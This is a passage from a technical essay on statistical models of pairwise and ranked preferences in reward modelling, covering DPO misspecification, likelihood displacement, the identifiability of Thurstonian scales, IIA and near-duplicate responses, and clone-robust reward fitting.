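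Real policies are less flexible than this calculation assumes, which causes a separate error. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the closest match to the true rewards among those the policy can express, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. The paper gives an example with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes the first more likely than the second, even though the second is best, and the policy's average reward falls below its starting value.

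The preferences in that example follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the error comes entirely from the policy's limits. In the example of A, A′ and B, the error arises entirely because the preferences don't follow the model. Training with DPO on overlapping pairs can produce both kinds of error, and a larger network would help only with the first.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO has another problem with similar responses that is easy to confuse with inflated gaps. The loss rewards a larger gap between the chosen and rejected responses, but both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. The lost probability goes to other responses, sometimes ones with the opposite meaning. When the researchers trained models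 to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply.

Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses, with the sole goal of making it refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate had fallen from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

They attribute displacement to the geometry of the network's representations. To compute a similarity score for a pair of responses, they summed the hidden representations over each response's tokens, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They then trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The higher a subset's scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, without exception. Edit distance, which counts the changes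 needed to turn one text into another, did not predict displacement. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals.

Likelihood displacement is a shift in probability during training, and it can occur without noisy judgments, even with one prompt and one correctly labeled pair. Inflated gaps come from the noise assumption used to convert preference rates into scores, and they arise in a separate reward model before anyone trains a policy. Correcting that assumption would reduce the gap DPO trains toward on a pair of similar responses, but it would not determine which responses gain the probability that the rejected one loses. Word overlap also affects the two problems differently, since two refusals with few words in common can cause displacement while a one-word correction may not. So if removing similar pairs improves a DPO-trained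 model, the improvement alone does not show which problem the pairs were causing.

### Whether correct order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. If they are right, inflated score gaps don't harm selection, though they still matter for reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues prove that a model which agrees with nearly all the labels will usually agree with the true order, but their proof assumes that the probability of a correct label depends only on the utility gap and increases with it. Bradley-Terry and Case V both satisfy this assumption. The proof doesn't cover preferences like those among the three responses, because two pairs have the same gap of 0.5, yet judges identify the better response 96 percent of the time in one and 64 percent in the other.

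The fitted score can rank B above A even when A is better. Suppose A is better than B by some amount, and A′ is still better than A by 0.5. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, B has the higher average win rate, and therefore the higher score, until A's advantage over B reaches 0.40. Just below that point, B still scores higher although nearly 61 percent of judges prefer A in a direct comparison, because A was also compared with its own corrected version.

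Sun and colleagues propose replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier, trained to predict whether a response won or lost without reference to its opponent. In their experiments, the classifier performed better with noisy labels. It would not help here, because it estimates each response's overall win rate, which is 80 percent for A′, 43 percent for B and 27 percent for A, so it also ranks B above A.

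Their experiments cannot show whether the defence works under correlated noise. The researchers used a strong reward model in place of human annotators and added errors at a rate that depended only on the difference between the two responses' scores. In one test on pairs with similar scores, comparing responses to different prompts improved the results considerably. But those pairs were similar in quality, not necessarily in text, and the simulated noise never cancelled between the two responses.

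The correct order can still be recovered in principle, because with symmetric noise the better response wins a majority of direct comparisons however much the two overlap. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace each pair's preference rate with the majority choice before fitting, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. For the three responses, this correctly puts A′ first and leaves A and B tied. But it requires several judgments of each pair and comparisons between all the responses. When each response appears once, with a single label, there is no majority to count, and the order of unrelated responses depends on the feature weights. The response with four merits then still scores below the one with a single correction.

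## What comparisons can reveal about the utility scale

A more flexible model might avoid these errors by giving each pair of responses its own correlation. Thurstone considered this in 1927 and rejected it because it has too many unknowns. If judges compare every pair among n responses, they provide n(n − 1)/2 preference rates, but the model has that many correlations to estimate, plus the utilities and standard deviations. One response sets the zero and the unit of the scale, so n − 1 utilities and n − 1 standard deviations remain. The unknowns therefore outnumber the rates by 2(n − 1), a gap that grows as responses are added. Five responses, for example, provide 10 rates for 18 unknowns: 10 correlations, 4 utilities and 4 standard deviations.

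With Thurstone's single correlation for all pairs, at least five responses, which involve 9 unknowns, are needed to provide enough rates. Even then, the solution may not be unique. If the standard deviations are all equal, Mosteller's theorem implies that any common correlation fits the rates equally well, however many responses there are.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. If it is not identifiable, neither more judgments of that kind nor a better algorithm will determine it.

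### Two scales with the same preference rates

Suppose three responses have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 on an even scale, with independent normal noise of variance 1. On an uneven scale, their utilities are 3, 1 and 0, and the variance of the noise difference, d², differs between pairs. The two scales produce identical preference rates.

| Pair | Gap and d², even scale | Gap and d², uneven scale | Gap divided by d, both scales | Preference rate, both scales |
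|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 2 over 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 1 over 3 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 4.5 | 1.41 | 92% |

The variances on the uneven scale are possible. They arise if the noise in every response has a standard deviation of 2, with a correlation of 0 between responses 1 and 2, 0.75 between 2 and 3, and 0.4375 between 1 and 3. The formula 2σ²(1 − ρ) then gives 8, 2 and 4.5. Three correlations a, b and c between −1 and 1 can occur together if 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² is positive, and here it is about 0.25.

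Both scales put the responses in the same order, but the two neighbouring gaps are equal on the even scale, while one is twice the other on the uneven scale. Case V fits the rates perfectly and returns the even scale whichever scale is true, so Mosteller's chi-square test would not reject the fit.

The rates do limit the relative sizes of the gaps. Let g be the gap between responses 1 and 2, and h the gap between 2 and 3. To match the rates, d must be g/0.71, h/0.71 and (g + h)/1.41 for the three pairs. By the triangle inequality, none of these can exceed the sum of the other two, so neither gap can be more than three times the other. Every ratio within those limits is compatible with the data.

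The order is identifiable here because the better response always wins most comparisons when the noise is symmetric. *Preference Identification* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for noiseless choices. Under suitable conditions, a finite number of choices reveals a person's preference order to any desired precision, but the utility function is harder to identify.

If tastes vary in a lopsided way, comparisons may not reveal even the order of average utilities. Suppose each user chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. Eighty percent of users prefer A to B 65 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent prefer B 99 percent of the time. A wins 52 percent of all comparisons, but the average utility of B is 0.42 higher because the minority's preference is much stronger. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that asking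 each user to repeat the comparison a fixed number of times does not remove the problem. Its proof constructs two populations whose repeated answers have the same distribution but whose average utilities rank the responses in opposite orders.

### The limits of pairwise data

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is general. They consider correlated probit with any covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each response's noise and the covariance of each pair. They show that for three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of utilities and covariances give the same preference rate for every pair. This holds even with trivial ambiguities excluded by requiring the utilities to sum to zero, each row of the covariance matrix to sum to zero, and the variances to sum to n, the number of responses. They also assume that the matrix has rank n − 1, so the noise has no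 redundancy beyond what the zero row sums impose.

When responses have equal utility, every preference rate is one half, whatever the correlations in their noise, so pairwise data contain no information about those correlations.

When the utilities all differ, an argument like the one for the two scales works for any number of responses. We can shift the utilities slightly without changing their order, and adjust d for each pair to keep the ratio of gap to d the same. If the shifts are small enough, some covariance matrix will produce the new values of d. Apart from changes to the scale's zero point and unit, there are n − 2 independent ways to shift n utilities. With two responses there are none, which is why the theorem requires at least three.

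### How rankings of three recover the scale

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that choices among three responses remove the ambiguity. Their proof first turns choices into rankings. Response 2 beats response 3 either because it is the best of the three or because it comes second to response 1. Therefore

P(1 over 2 over 3) = P(2 over 3) − P(2 is the best of the three).

The rest of the proof is geometric. Choices depend only on differences between perceived values, and for three responses we can draw these differences as a point on a plane. Normally distributed noise spreads the points into an oval cloud. Three lines, each marking a tie between two responses, cross at one point and divide the plane into six sectors, one for each possible ranking. The probability of a ranking is the share of the cloud in its sector.

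Stretching the plane until the cloud is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, changes the angles between the lines but not the share of the cloud in each sector. The share on one side of a line is a pairwise preference rate, and it determines how far the line is from the centre of the cloud. This distance is the utility gap divided by d, and pairwise data provide only this ratio.

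Rankings also determine the angles between the lines. Once the distances of two lines are known, the share of the cloud between them depends on the angle at which they cross, and only one angle gives the observed share. This angle corresponds to the correlation between two noise differences, such as the one between responses 1 and 2 and the one between responses 2 and 3. These two differences add up to the difference between 1 and 3, so the three values of d form the sides of a triangle. The angles determine the triangle's shape but leave its overall size arbitrary. Multiplying each d by the normal deviate of its pair gives the utility gaps in a common unit. With more than three responses, the side that two triangles share sets their relative size.

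For example, the correlation between the two neighbouring noise differences is −0.5 on the even scale and −0.69 on the uneven one. If judges pick the best of all three responses, the normal model predicts the following choices.

| Response chosen as best | Even scale | Uneven scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.9% |

Response 3 wins much less often on the uneven scale because noise that raises it above response 1 usually raises response 2 as well. Of 200 judges, about 9 would choose response 3 if the even scale were correct, and about 2 would if the uneven scale were correct. Pairwise judgments could not distinguish the two scales, no matter how many were collected.

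The proof requires slightly more than best-of-three choices. For one set of three responses, these choices provide only two independent rates, because the third follows from the others. The two utility gaps and three values of d make five unknowns, and fixing the arbitrary unit leaves four. The formula for ranking probabilities therefore needs pairwise rates too, and the paper's theorem on sample size assumes complete rankings of three responses.

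### The number of rankings required

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates every utility and covariance to within ε. It needs on the order of n²/ε² rankings, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can improve on this dependence on n and ε, because each pair must appear in enough rankings to estimate its covariance.

Even the lower bound requires many rankings. Suppose a developer wants 95 percent confidence that every estimated covariance is within 0.0125 of its true value, with the average variance scaled to 1. Each pair must then appear in at least about 300 rankings. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, and each ranking covers three of them, so the developer needs at least about 4,500 rankings for that prompt alone.

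The upper bound is too loose for planning an experiment. It contains the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. Even if all six rankings are equally likely, this factor is about 5 × 10¹⁸, and it grows quickly as the rarest ranking becomes less likely. The algorithm may need far fewer rankings in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Experiments on synthetic data, sushi and films

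Cherapanamjeri and colleagues compared correlated probit with logit, which extends Bradley-Terry to several options with independent noise. They trained one version of probit on pairwise choices and another on best-of-three choices. Each model used a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two other items that person preferred. The table gives median accuracies on synthetic data.

| True utilities | True covariances between items | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
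|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Zero | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal | All +1 or −1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Equal | Random | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Random | Zero | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Random | All +1 or −1 | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Random | Random | 63% | 68% | 71% |

When utilities were equal, the pairwise version did no better than guessing, as the theorem predicts. When utilities differed and there were no correlations, it did worse than logit, and pairwise training produced spurious correlations. It did well in the fifth row, probably because perfectly correlated items with different utilities produce unanimous preferences, which pairwise data reveal. Pairs can therefore carry useful information even though the theorem rules out full identification from them.

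The researchers then used real rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films, in 16 combinations of dataset and input features. To the nearest percentage point, best-of-three training beat pairwise training in all 16, by one to five points. It tied with logit in 14, lost in one and won in one. The win was on a set of sushi preferences, the only dataset in which every person had ranked every item, and accuracy there rose from 66 to 68 percent. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues say the gain was modest because average preferences dominate these datasets.

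The test also measures only whether a model predicts the preferred item, so a model could badly distort the gaps between utilities without losing much accuracy. The results are therefore weak evidence that the choice between logit and probit doesn't matter for reward sizes.

The fitted correlations suggest that similar items share much of the variation in people's tastes. The correlation was 0.56 between *Spider-Man* and *Spider-Man 2*, 0.66 between two *Lord of the Rings* films, and −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. The correlations also changed the best two-item sushi menu. Under logit, it was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, two popular items that appeal to the same people. Under probit, sea urchin replaced the fatty tuna because it divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna.

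### Correlations that no comparison can identify

Even complete rankings do not determine the within-pair correlations. Cattelan gives an example with two covariance matrices for three items. In one, all variances are 1 and all covariances are 0. In the other, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and the covariances are 0.125 for items 1 and 2, 0 for items 1 and 3, and 0.375 for items 2 and 3. The correlation between items 2 and 3 is 0 in the first matrix and 0.27 in the second. But in both matrices the variance of the noise difference is 2 for every pair, and the differences have the same correlations with each other, so no comparison or ranking can distinguish the two matrices.

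A general way to construct such equivalent matrices is to assign each item a number and add to every entry of the matrix the numbers of the two items it refers to. Each item's variance then changes by twice its number, and the covariance of two items changes by the sum of their numbers, so the changes cancel in σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2. Any numbers work if the result is still a possible covariance matrix. Using the same number for every item corresponds to a mood that raises or lowers all perceived values together.

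This ambiguity is harmless for utility gaps, because they depend on the correlation only through d. An analyst who knows the relative sizes of d can recover the relative gaps without knowing how much of the noise the items share. With pairwise data, however, d itself is uncertain.

### When each judge compares every pair

Pairwise choices can provide nearly the same information as rankings if the same judge compares all the pairs. Suppose each judge compares responses 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3. The researcher then sees how often the same judge prefers both 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, which reveals the correlation between the two noise differences. If different judges compare each pair, the researcher can't observe those joint frequencies.

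Rung-Ching Tsai studied this design in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment* (2003). According to Cattelan, Tsai found that a model with correlated utilities and pair-specific error requires n + 2 constraints. One sets the zero of the utilities, n remove the ambiguity in the covariance matrix, and one sets the unit. The normalization used by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also imposes n + 2 constraints: one on the utilities, one on each row of the covariance matrix, and one on the total variance.

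In *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007) show that real comparison data can leave both the correlations between preferences and the overall scale of the utilities uncertain. Ninety-six female students saw pairs drawn from three former first ladies and three athletes, and chose which person in each pair they would rather talk with for an hour. The fitted correlation between preferences for Nancy Reagan and Hillary Clinton was −0.37. But a model with a correlation of −0.51 fitted exactly as well, and Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández preferred it because it was easier to interpret. Moving from one solution to the other multiplies all the utilities by about 1.05, so the relative gaps between them stay the same.

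The variances of the differences are less of a problem in this design. In 2001, Maydeu-Olivares set them all to 1 because binary choices might not identify them, but he later concluded in *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data* that fixing one of them is enough. For seven items, which form 21 pairs, the earlier approach imposed 20 unnecessary restrictions.

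He also simulated how many judges such an analysis needs. With seven items and the same amount of pair-specific error for every pair, 100 judges were enough for accurate estimates. When the model allowed the error to differ between pairs, the estimated error variances were 6 to 28 percent too high on average even with 500 judges, although the average utility estimates were within 2 percent. The second case is the relevant one here because overlap could well make the error differ between pairs.

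The design depends on stable differences between judges. A judge who dislikes numbered lists will carry that taste across comparisons, but a slip in reading may affect only one. If all the noise were momentary, like the slip, a judge's three answers would be as independent as answers from three different judges, and their joint frequencies would add no information. A ranking of three doesn't have this weakness, because the same momentary noise affects all three responses in one judgment.

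### Two claims about identifiability

Identifiability results existed before the 2025 paper by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, although they write that there were none. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, introduced classes of covariance matrices that rankings cannot distinguish, and fully described the classes for Case III and Case V. Tsai's 2003 paper extended the analysis to judges who compare every pair. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues themselves cite David Bunch's 1991 work on removing the ambiguities in probit models. The clearer advances in their paper are the constructive proof for three-way data and the upper and lower bounds on the number of rankings.

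*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) overstates what comparisons can identify. The authors fitted models with correlated noise to 1.37 million comparisons among 129 chatbots. They correctly point out that many covariance matrices give the same variances of the differences, but then describe those variances as "unique and identifiable". A covariance matrix determines those variances, but that doesn't mean the choices do. In their likelihood, the variances appear only in the ratio of score gap to d, and the even and uneven scales have identical ratios with different variances.

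Their fitted model may still have a unique solution, because it restricts the covariance matrix. It gives each chatbot a variance and three numbers that describe what it shares with others. Together with the scores, this makes 645 parameters before normalization, far fewer than the 3,455 pairs of chatbots in the data. But any identification then comes partly from the restriction, as with Thurstone's single correlation, so a different restriction could give different variances. When Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 30 models, the rankings divided mainly by whether the model had a covariance structure.

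### Four ways to collect comparisons

The designs differ in what they would identify even with unlimited judgments. The table assumes normal noise.

| Design | What the data determine | Order | Relative utility gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt | The ratio of gap to d for that pair | Within the pair | Not identified |
| All pairs, with different judges for each | The ratio for every pair | Identified | Limited to a range |
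| All pairs, with each judge comparing all of them | The ratios and the correlations between differences | Identified | Identified if judges have stable differences |
| Best-of-three choices plus pairwise rates, or full rankings of three | The ratios and the correlations between differences | Identified | Identified |

Most reward-modelling datasets use the first design. The last two designs identify the gaps among responses to one prompt, but each prompt still has its own unit of utility. Similarly, Cattelan writes that an analyst can combine paired comparisons from two studies of drinks only if at least one drink appears in both.

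Letting judges declare a tie can add information to any of these designs. Suppose judges declare a tie whenever the perceived difference is less than 0.25. One pair has a utility gap of 0.5 and a d of 0.28, and another has a gap of 2.5 and a d of 1.41. Judges who must choose prefer the better response 96 percent of the time in both pairs. If ties are allowed, the model predicts 18 percent ties for the first pair and 3 percent for the second. If the threshold is the same for every pair, the rates of wins, losses and ties determine both the gap and d in units of that threshold.

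A common threshold is a strong assumption, since judges may also declare a tie because they overlooked an edit. The tie models of Ameli and colleagues do not make this assumption. They apply the threshold after dividing the score gap by d, so ties provide no separate information about d. In a related result, *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish lasting disagreement between people from cases in which people had no definite preference, but that allowing abstentions makes some of these cases distinguishable.

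Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what developers do with the reward. Joar Skalse and colleagues develop this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). A reward function is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set of possibilities without singling one out. The data are good enough for a given use if every reward function in that set leads to the same result. With normal noise, comparisons of all pairs are good enough for choosing the best response, because every scale that fits them puts the responses in the same order.

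Pairwise judgments from separate judges are not good enough for reinforcement learning, which maximises average utility. The uneven scale and its mirror image, with utilities of 3, 2 and 0, fit the same preference rates. But always giving response 2 is worse than giving responses 1 and 3 equally often on the uneven scale, and better on its mirror image. A developer therefore could not determine which policy to choose, even with unlimited judgments of this kind.

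## Near-duplicates when more than two responses are ranked

Choices among three responses can identify the utility scale, but only if the model allows correlated noise. Multinomial logit, the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to longer lists, doesn't allow it. It sets the probability of choosing A from a list to exp(u(A)) divided by the sum of exp(u) over every response on the list. When the list contains near-duplicates, this formula produces an error that doesn't arise with pairs.

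The error comes from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a property that the psychologist Duncan Luce made the basis of a theory of choice in 1959. IIA requires the ratio of two options' choice probabilities to stay the same whatever other options are available. Multinomial logit always satisfies IIA because the ratio for A and B is exp(u(A) − u(B)), which doesn't depend on the utility of any other option.

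### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus with the same route and timetable, and nobody cares about the colour. We would expect half the commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus. But IIA keeps the ratio of drivers to blue-bus riders at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally popular, so the model predicts that each option gets a third of the commuters, which means a third of the drivers switch to a bus.

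Betancourt's *Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) shows that if the initial odds of driving are r, IIA implies that adding a second bus lowers the drivers' share from r/(r + 1) to r/(r + 2), for example from 75 to 60 percent. Removing a bus causes the opposite error. If 75 percent drive and 12.5 percent take each bus, IIA implies that 86 percent will drive once the red bus stops running, although its riders could board the blue one. Betancourt adds that the predicted fall in driving could be reasonable if a second bus shortened the wait or freed up seats.

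The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's theory in 1960, with the example of a choice between a Debussy quartet and two performances of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors. The origin of the bus example is uncertain. Blavatskyy (2023) attributes it to Debreu, while the University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) attributes it to Daniel McFadden.

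The waiting times used earlier to derive Bradley-Terry show how independent Gumbel noise produces IIA. Each option has an exponential waiting time, and the option with the shortest wait wins. If the rates are a, b and c, A wins with probability a / (a + b + c) and B with probability b / (a + b + c). The ratio of these probabilities is a/b for any c, so adding a third option takes wins from the other two in proportion to how often each won before.

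If the noise is independent, the red bus gets its own noise draw, which gives buses a second chance to beat the car. In reality, a commuter who feels like taking the bus today feels the same about both buses, so the buses share one draw and the car wins half the time. Replacing the Gumbel distribution with a normal one wouldn't help if the noise stayed independent. The ratios between choice probabilities would no longer be exactly constant, but three options with equal utilities would still each be chosen one third of the time, by symmetry.

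### How this differs from an inflated gap

In the bus example, every pair of options splits the commuters evenly, so Bradley-Terry fits all three pairs perfectly and correctly gives the options equal scores. Its prediction is wrong only when all three options are offered together. An inflated score gap, by contrast, can arise with only two responses. Both errors come from ignoring correlated noise, but either can occur without the other.

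Near-duplicates can also push scores in different directions. Copies of equal value split their supporters, so each looks less popular than it would alone. If one copy is slightly better, it takes nearly all the supporters, and the other looks much worse than it is. In the earlier example, A and B are equally good, and A′ is A with one correction. If judges pick the best of the three, the model with correlated noise predicts that 62 percent will choose A′, 36 percent B and 2 percent A. Multinomial logit then puts B about 2.8 points above A, although judges who compare the two directly split evenly. The Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of all three pairs gave B a false lead of only 0.50.

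### A reward model that favours the less popular response

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, showed that split support can reverse a reward model's preferences. Their one prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short denial, while GPT-4 tended to add information about him. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to act as someone who wanted a concise answer in 30 percent of cases and as someone who wanted to learn about the question in the other 70 percent. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70 percent of the time, whether the query contained one such response or three.

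The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query in the first set had one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, while each query in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. They trained a reward model on each set and tested both on 1,000 new pairs. The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response about 70 percent of the time and almost always scored GPT-4's response higher. The one trained on four responses per query picked the preferred response less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's response higher.

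As with the buses, the three GPT-4 responses split 70 percent of the choices, about 23 percent each, while the single GPT-3.5 response gets 30 percent. A multinomial logit model fitted to these shares scores GPT-3.5 higher by ln(30/23.3), or 0.25. Fitted to pairs with one response from each model, it scores GPT-4 higher by ln(70/30), or 0.85.

The ranking reverses when the popular kind of response makes up a larger share of the menu than of the choices, here 75 percent against 70. If 80 percent of annotators had preferred GPT-4, it would have stayed ahead, but by 0.29 instead of the 1.39 expected from pairwise comparisons. The reversal depended on the mix the researchers chose, but some bias against GPT-4 would have appeared at any level of support. The paper reports results for only one prompt, though Xu and colleagues say that others gave similar results. A language model with two fixed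 instructions also behaves more consistently than a group of people.

Xu and colleagues also proved a general version for a population with two groups, each of which likes one kind of response and is indifferent between responses of that kind. Suppose the starting policy produces the popular kind 80 percent of the time and each query contains four of its responses. Among queries that contain both kinds, the popular kind then makes up 66 percent of the responses on average. If fewer than 66 percent of people prefer it, the fitted reward favours the other kind, and with enough data the optimized policy produces almost nothing else. DPO fails under the same conditions. A starting policy that produces the popular kind more often makes failure more likely, because more of the comparisons are then between two responses of that kind.

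A mixed query with only two responses has one of each kind, so the majority's preference prevails. Xu and colleagues therefore say that the flaw "is not pronounced" in the most common approach, which fits a reward model to pairs of responses and then optimizes a policy.

Xu and colleagues found an exception among methods that use a policy's own log-probabilities as the reward. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one idea, which has 10 possible phrasings, and 40 percent prefer another, which has 100. Fitting the pairwise choices makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the second. The two ideas' total probabilities are then in the ratio 15 to 100, so the policy expresses the more popular idea only 13 percent of the time. They expect such methods to favour long answers, since a longer message usually has more equivalent wordings.

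### Correcting the choice formula for similar options

Duplicates are a constant problem in robotics, because a robot arm can reach its goal by endlessly many slightly different paths. The standard model of how people choose among such paths, Boltzmann rationality, is multinomial logit applied to trajectories. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, corrected it by dividing each option's weight by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

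weight of A = exp(u(A)) / (sum of the similarities between A and every option, including A itself).

The probability of choosing A is its weight divided by the total weight. Similarity is highest for options with identical features and falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. If identical options have a similarity of 1 and the car has a similarity of 0 to each bus, the similarities sum to 1 for the car and 2 for each bus. With equal utilities, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which gives the expected shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent.

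Bobu and colleagues tested the formula online by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Another 37 people saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, equally long and similar to the original right-hand path. Multinomial logit predicted that the left share would fall to 23 percent, and the corrected formula predicted no change. The observed share was 41 percent, which is enough to reject the logit prediction and supports a correction. The size of that correction remains uncertain because, with only 37 people, the true share could be anywhere from about 26 to 57 percent.

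The choice of formula also affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. If many similar paths were available, multinomial logit makes the demonstrated path improbable under any reward function, so the robot learns too little from it. The robot learns too much from a path with few neighbours. In one experiment, 12 people showed a robot arm how to carry a coffee mug while keeping it away from a laptop. With the corrected formula, inferences from single demonstrations depended less on which alternative paths the algorithm had sampled, provided it sampled no more than 100. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, however, the uncorrected formula was more consistent. Neither result measures accuracy, because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions.

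The correction has no effect with only two options. Similarity is symmetric, so the two sums are equal and cancel, leaving Bradley-Terry. If 96 percent of judges prefer A′ to A, the corrected formula still gives a gap of 3.22. Nested logit, by contrast, adjusts both the gap within a pair and how support is divided among three or more options.

### Splitting longer lists into pairs

Developers can avoid multinomial logit by turning each list into pairs and fitting the usual loss. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI had people rank four to nine responses and trained the reward model on every pair in each ranking. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting choices into pairs might be more robust than fitting them directly, but they did not test this. Whether the conversion works depends on whether judges rank the whole list or only name a favourite.

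Suppose people rank three responses, two of a kind that 60 percent of them prefer and one of a less popular kind. Then 60 percent will rank both popular responses above the other one, so each pair of different kinds shows the same 60 percent preference as a direct comparison. The third response doesn't affect a pair's order, because that order depends only on the value the judge perceives in each of the two.

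If people only name a favourite, developers can pair the winner with each loser but learn nothing about the order of the losers. Each popular response wins 30 percent of the time and the unpopular one 40 percent, so in 100 queries the unpopular response beats a given popular one in 40 pairs and loses to it in 30. Bradley-Terry puts the unpopular response ahead by ln(40/30), or 0.29, the same wrong answer that multinomial logit gives. The two models always agree when every query offers the same list, because the odds between two responses in the converted pairs equal their odds of winning on the full list.

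The distinction matters for feedback from everyday use. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest several messages to a customer-service agent, who sends one of them. The choice shows which message the agent preferred, but not how the agent would rank the others.

Complete rankings avoid the menu error but not the inflated gap. Splitting many rankings of A, A′ and B into pairs produces equal numbers of all three comparisons, which is the same mix that gave B its false lead over A.

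### Robustness to approximate clones

Adding a copy of a response can change the fitted scores even when judges only see pairs. In voting theory, independence of clones requires that adding a copy of a candidate not change an election's outcome, except for which copy wins. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this idea to reward models. Since exact copies are rare, they consider responses that are close but not identical.

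Under their definition, a fitting method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the new response a score within δ of its neighbour's. The definition assumes that observed preference rates equal the true ones, so it doesn't account for sampling error.

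Regularized maximum likelihood, which is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on large scores, fails this test. The proof uses three responses, X, Y and Z, and three groups of annotators with different tastes, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. Overall, 64 percent prefer X to Y, 64 percent prefer Y to Z, and 55 percent prefer Z to X. The fitted scores rank the responses by average win rate, counting each response as winning 50 percent of the time against itself.

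| Response | Average win rate | Average win rate after adding a copy of Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 53% | 51% |
| Y | 50% | 53% |
| Z | 47% | 48% |

Adding a copy of Z makes comparisons with Z count twice. Y usually wins these comparisons and X usually loses them, so Y overtakes X even though nobody's opinion of either has changed. Correlated noise can have a similar effect even when everyone has the same tastes. A and B start with equal scores, but adding A′, a near-duplicate of A, pushes A below B.

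Adding a response can change which one ranks highest even if it doesn't resemble any existing response. In an example from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, three of five people prefer blue to red. When green is added, two people rank it between red and blue and three rank it last, which gives red the highest average win rate. They describe this as a violation of IIA in the economist Kenneth Arrow's sense, which concerns how a group's ranking depends on its members' rankings. Bradley-Terry satisfies Luce's IIA as a model of choice, but the scores fitted with it violate Arrow's. The paper proposes replacing scores with a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats by majority preference. Adding copies of a response doesn't change the probabilities of the others, but the lottery provides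 no utility scale.

Procaccia and colleagues keep the scores and change the weights. They treat each response as a point in an embedding space and give it a weight equal to the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply the loss for each pair by both responses' weights. For example, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth is added at (0.9, 1), most of its weight comes from the response at (1, 1). Those two have a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that (1, 1) had alone, and the other two weights barely change. In the example with X, Y and Z, two copies of Z would each get half of Z's weight, and X would stay ahead.

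Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted estimator is robust to approximate clones. They illustrate the result with descriptions of Paris that emphasized food, art or romance. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated annotators with three different tastes. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly affected the rewards under the weighted one. They present this as a single example and draw no conclusion about how often clones cause problems in practice.

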